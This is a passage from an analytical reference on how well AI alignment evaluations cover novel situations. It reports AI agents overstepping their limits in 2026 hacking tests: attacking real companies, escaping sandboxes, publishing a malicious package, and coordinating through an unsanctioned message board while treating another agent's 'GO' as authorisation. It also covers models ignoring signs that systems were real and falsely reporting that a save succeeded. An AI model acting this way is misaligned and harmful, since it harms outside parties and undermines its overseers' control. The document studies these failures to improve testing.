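- A save fails, and the agent reports that it succeeded. Petrova and Burden's scenarios could miss this if every simulated tool works.
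- A requester cancels a payment and the agent makes it anyway, or somebody without authority cancels it and the agent obeys.
- A manager withdraws the agent's access while a server is also failing, and the agent treats the withdrawal as one more fault to work around. An evaluation can include both kinds of change separately without ever combining them.

### The coverage argument

These gaps matter because of a short argument:

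1. A clean record limits the failure rate only for the kinds of case that the generator produces.
2. Real use includes other kinds of case.
3. A model's failure rate can be much higher for one kind of case than for another.
4. A clean record therefore does not, by itself, limit the failure rate in real use.

The first step follows from statistics, since the 3/n bound assumes that new cases come from the same generator as the test cases. The second step is hard to dispute because websites go down, administrators change permissions, companies add tools and people change their minds.

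There is a good deal of evidence for the third step. Jha and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 65 percent of runs with an ordinary error and in almost no successful runs without one. In AISI's simulated break-outs, more explicit wording about internet access reduced Astra's rate of out-of-scope attacks from 12 to 0.4 percent. Differences between a test and real use can also make a model behave worse in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), running the company's models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in one hacking test by more than a factor of 100.

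An example with assumed numbers shows how much a small untested share of tasks can matter. Suppose an agent fails in 0.13 percent of familiar cases, the upper bound after 2,300 independent sessions without a failure. Suppose also that 1 percent of real tasks involve changed dynamics, and that the agent fails in 10 percent of those.

In a million tasks, the 990,000 familiar ones produce 1,287 failures and the 10,000 with changed dynamics produce 1,000. The overall failure rate is 0.23 percent, but the changed tasks, which are 1 percent of the total, account for about 44 percent of failures. The next table shows how the result depends on the assumed 10 percent failure rate for changed tasks.

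| Failure rate with changed dynamics | Overall failure rate | Share of failures from the changed 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.13% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 44% |
| 65% | 0.78% | 83% |

The first row describes a model that handles changed dynamics as well as it handles everything else. The last row is an extreme case because it uses the rate from Jha and colleagues' permissive set-ups. A test with only familiar cases would give the same result in all four rows.

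Testing with changed dynamics need not require many cases. If the true failure rate on such cases is 10 percent, the chance that 100 independent ones contain no failure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But a random sample of 100 real tasks would include only one such case on average, so the evaluator has to create them deliberately.

Inferring from a clean evaluation record that the risk in real use is low requires assuming that the model behaves about as well in the untested kinds of case as in the tested ones. This does not mean that the risk is high.

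### Whether one general factor covers the untested kinds

Petrova and Burden's results offer some support for that premise, because models that did well on one of their 37 behaviours usually did well on others. Correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3 percent were positive.

Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores, called components, that capture the most variation between models. The first component explained 60.2 percent of the variation and the second only 7.8 percent. Random data of the same size would rarely produce a first component even a quarter as strong. They compare this general alignment factor to the *g* factor in research on human intelligence, and suggest that it might predict how a model will score on untested behaviours.

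If they are right, testers could use a few well-chosen behaviours to estimate the rest. Those estimates may not extend to untested kinds of novelty, because all 37 behaviours came from one suite, in which a simulated user talks to a model under pressure. The factor suggests that a model that resists flattery will probably also protect private data in a similar conversation, but it provides no direct evidence about what the model does when a tool stops working.

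The general factor also describes differences between models, not failure rates, so even a perfect factor would not let evaluators use a model's clean record in one kind of case to put an upper limit on its failure rate in another. Suppose model A fails in 0.13 percent of familiar cases and 10 percent of cases with changed dynamics, while model B fails in 0.26 percent and 20 percent. The familiar cases rank the two models correctly for both situations, but each model's failure rate under changed dynamics is about 77 times its rate in familiar cases.

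There are also reasons to doubt how general the factor is. Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, so they could not run the standard checks of whether their sample was adequate. Among the 19 models with a published capability score, the factor correlated with capability at 0.72, so about half of its variation overlaps with capability. They also acknowledge that developers may train for many good behaviours at once, which would produce the same pattern without a single underlying trait.

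Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not fit the general factor, with a correlation of −0.113, compared with 0.963 for strategic deception. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that generally aligned models show less self-preservation. But if a high score on this behaviour means good conduct, as it does elsewhere in the suite, the negative correlation would mean that they show slightly more. The correlation is too weak to support either reading. It does suggest that a good general score is almost no evidence about self-preservation, one of the behaviours for which reassurance would be most valuable.

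Two of Anthropic's simulated break-outs are a small test of whether good conduct carries over between situations. One is a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model must break into a computer and find hidden data, but the only solution lies outside the permitted area. The other is a set of coding tasks the model cannot complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computer environment.

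| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag (%) | Attempted sandbox escape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but in a third of the capture-the-flag runs it did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Eight models from one company are too few for a firm conclusion, and Anthropic warns that the exact ordering depends on details of the auditor. Still, a model's rank on one test did not predict its rank on the other, even though the two tests are much more alike than a conversation about a business plan and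 a failed save.

Some improvements do carry over. Anthropic found that its recent models were less prone to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing), although it had not been tracking this problem closely during training. This suggests that a general tendency towards good behaviour probably exists, which is a reason to expect a well-behaved model to do better than a badly behaved one in a new situation, but the new situation still needs to be tested.

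### Whether any generator can cover an open world

A second objection is that adding missing kinds of case can never make the evaluations complete. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that works by generating novelties must be incomplete. Such a theory starts with defined worlds and a list of transformations between them, which determine in advance everything it can produce, so by definition it describes a closed world.

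They compare their framework to an equation f(x, y) = 0, which defines a shape whether or not anybody has a procedure for drawing it. The framework likewise provides only conditions for novelty. Its definitions allow a method for generating novelties but don't require one.

T-SAL, Molineaux and colleagues' formal language, lets designers combine transformations into an unlimited number of new environments, but they cannot use it to describe a robot losing its GPS signal. A taxonomy could nominally include such events by adding a category for everything else, but nobody can write test cases for that category.

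Even a named category of novelty is too broad for an evaluation to certify that a model can handle all of it. For example, a read-only directory and an internet connection that should have been closed can both count as changed dynamics, but a model that copes with the first may do badly with the second. A mark of "varied on purpose" in the coverage table therefore means that an evaluation contains some changes of that kind, but not necessarily enough of them.

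Given this objection, evaluators cannot certify that this table or any other is complete, but they can still estimate how much they have missed. They could draw a random sample of real tasks and count how many contain a change that no test includes. If none of 3,000 independent tasks did, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such tasks would be 0.1 percent, so they would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate even if the model failed all of them.

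This check uses Boult and colleagues' approach, since it requires only a way to recognise untested changes, not generate them. But reviewers would miss a change that left no trace in the records, and the estimate would become outdated as users and tools changed.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, several organisations found that models had acted against real third parties during hacking tests. We can use these incidents to check the coverage table, because they show which kinds of novelty models met when something went wrong. The last column of the table below gives this reference's own classification.

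| Tester | What was new | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents with separate tasks made contact and gave each other instructions | New agents; other agents' goals |
| Anthropic | The internet was reachable although the instructions said it was not | Changed dynamics; real outsiders as a new kind of target |
| AISI | The agents had real internet access, without explicit limits on what they could do there | Real outsiders as a new kind of target |
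| Meta | A faulty set-up gave the model internet access | Changed dynamics; real outsiders as a new kind of target |
| Google | The model reached real companies' systems | Real outsiders as a new kind of target |

The OpenAI incident in July, which led to the honeypot test, involved the most kinds of novelty at once. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they turned shared software into a message board. They also got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to look for solutions.

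Messages from other agents could change what an agent was trying to do. One agent hesitated because its task did not include attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a hack that agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days for the investigation.

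The agents created this novelty themselves, and the designers had not planned it. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' game-playing agent created an unfamiliar world by destroying all the monsters. A test with a single agent and a fixed environment would not have produced this novelty. OpenAI's message-board test now covers part of this gap, but OpenAI notes that it does not yet measure how often agents working for the same user in the same coding software contact each other.

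Anthropic's four incidents began more simply, with a misconfiguration that left internet access open in exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, and their instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 moved on to unrelated systems after their assigned targets became unavailable.

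Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three of these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed and said they thought everything was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that excuse. When separate copies of Mythos 5 read each tool result on its own, they judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions.

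In Boult and colleagues' terms, this looks like an ignored novelty rather than an imperceptible one, although the classification is an interpretation. The model did not act on evidence that it observed and could recognise. Evaluators can therefore test for this by presenting a model with such evidence and checking whether it stops.

The internal research model stopped after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point many times, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

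Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers in UK AISI's incident had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident did not depend on a false statement about the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI explained that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs, or 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. That rate is close to the 10 percent in the worked example, but a single challenge is a poor basis for estimating a general rate.

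Less is public about the other cases. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the testing company Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) names the model as Muse Spark 1.1. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) describes three Google cases in which the model ended each intrusion once it determined that it had accessed a real company's systems.

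The incidents fit the coverage argument fairly well. Anthropic reports that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its earlier audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. The triggering conditions were also rare. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet. Yet when Anthropic recreated those conditions in the capture-the-flag test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. The rate would probably be lower in a fixed environment, because the auditor in this test tried to provoke such behaviour.

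But the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. All of them happened in hacking tests, where the models were assigned to attack computers and generally had fewer safeguards than released products. Companies also searched these tests especially closely after OpenAI's disclosure.

In every evaluation in the coverage table, the model's actions have no effect on outsiders, a fixed feature that the table doesn't list. Evaluators can't let a model harm real people to find out whether it would, but keeping this feature fixed limits what the newer tests can show. In Anthropic's recreated exercises, models took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The tests therefore can't show how often a model would wrongly judge a real situation to be fake.

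Tests modelled on one incident may also fail to reveal harmful behaviour that appears in other scenarios. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, but two of them, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

### A paired alignment test

A paired test would measure the effect of novelty on alignment directly. The evaluator runs the same task in two versions that differ by one controlled change, and compares how often the model misbehaves. AGNI, the tool that breaks agents' assumptions on the command line, uses such pairs to measure competence, and Jha and colleagues used matched runs for ordinary errors. The following design, which is this reference's own sketch, extends the idea to any kind of novelty:

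1. Choose a task that the model normally completes without misbehaving.
2. Write down one change and the assumption it breaks. For example, the directory becomes read-only, which breaks the assumption that saving works.
3. State who made the change and why, and make this information available to the agent, because it determines whether a workaround such as restoring write access counts as a violation.
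4. Start both versions normally, and introduce the change after several ordinary steps.
5. Judge every run against the same list of misaligned actions, and record separately whether the agent completed the task.

The main result is the misalignment gap:

misalignment gap = misaligned share of changed runs − misaligned share of original runs

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 independent pairs. In 21 pairs the agent misbehaves only in the changed version, in one pair only in the original, and in the rest it behaves well in both. The agent therefore misbehaves in 10.5 percent of the changed versions and 0.5 percent of the originals, a gap of 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14 points. If the change had no effect, each of the 22 pairs with different results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 1 would occur about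 once in 91,000 tests.

The evaluator can multiply this gap by an estimate of how often the change occurs. If saves fail for this reason in 1 percent of real tasks, a gap of 10 percentage points adds about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The evaluator could estimate that frequency from company logs, but no alignment test can measure it.

The design also needs a control, because an agent might behave differently in response to any unexpected event, or because the interruption made the task look like a test. A third version could include an equally noticeable but harmless change, such as a renamed directory. If misbehaviour rises only when saving fails, the blocked action is the likely cause. The evaluator should also compare how often the model mentions being tested in each version.

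Unlike AGNI's tasks, some of the changed tasks should have no permitted solution, so that the right response is to stop and say why.

In its investigation of Mythos 5, Anthropic replayed the transcript from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. A test that placed the reminder only immediately before the next action would have made the model look much more obedient than it was.

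Another change strengthened the evidence that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent. When told outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

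Those replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so some of the misbehaviour may have been the model continuing an established pattern. Starting both versions from the beginning avoids this. Pairing also reduces the effect of judge errors. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient will often affect both conditions similarly.

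A paired test covers only changes that someone has thought of, and a small gap for read-only directories would not show that the gap for withdrawn instructions is also small. An evaluator would need separate pairs for each kind of change, and some pairs that combine two. They could reasonably start with the changes most common in users' records, then add the rarer ones that could do the most harm.
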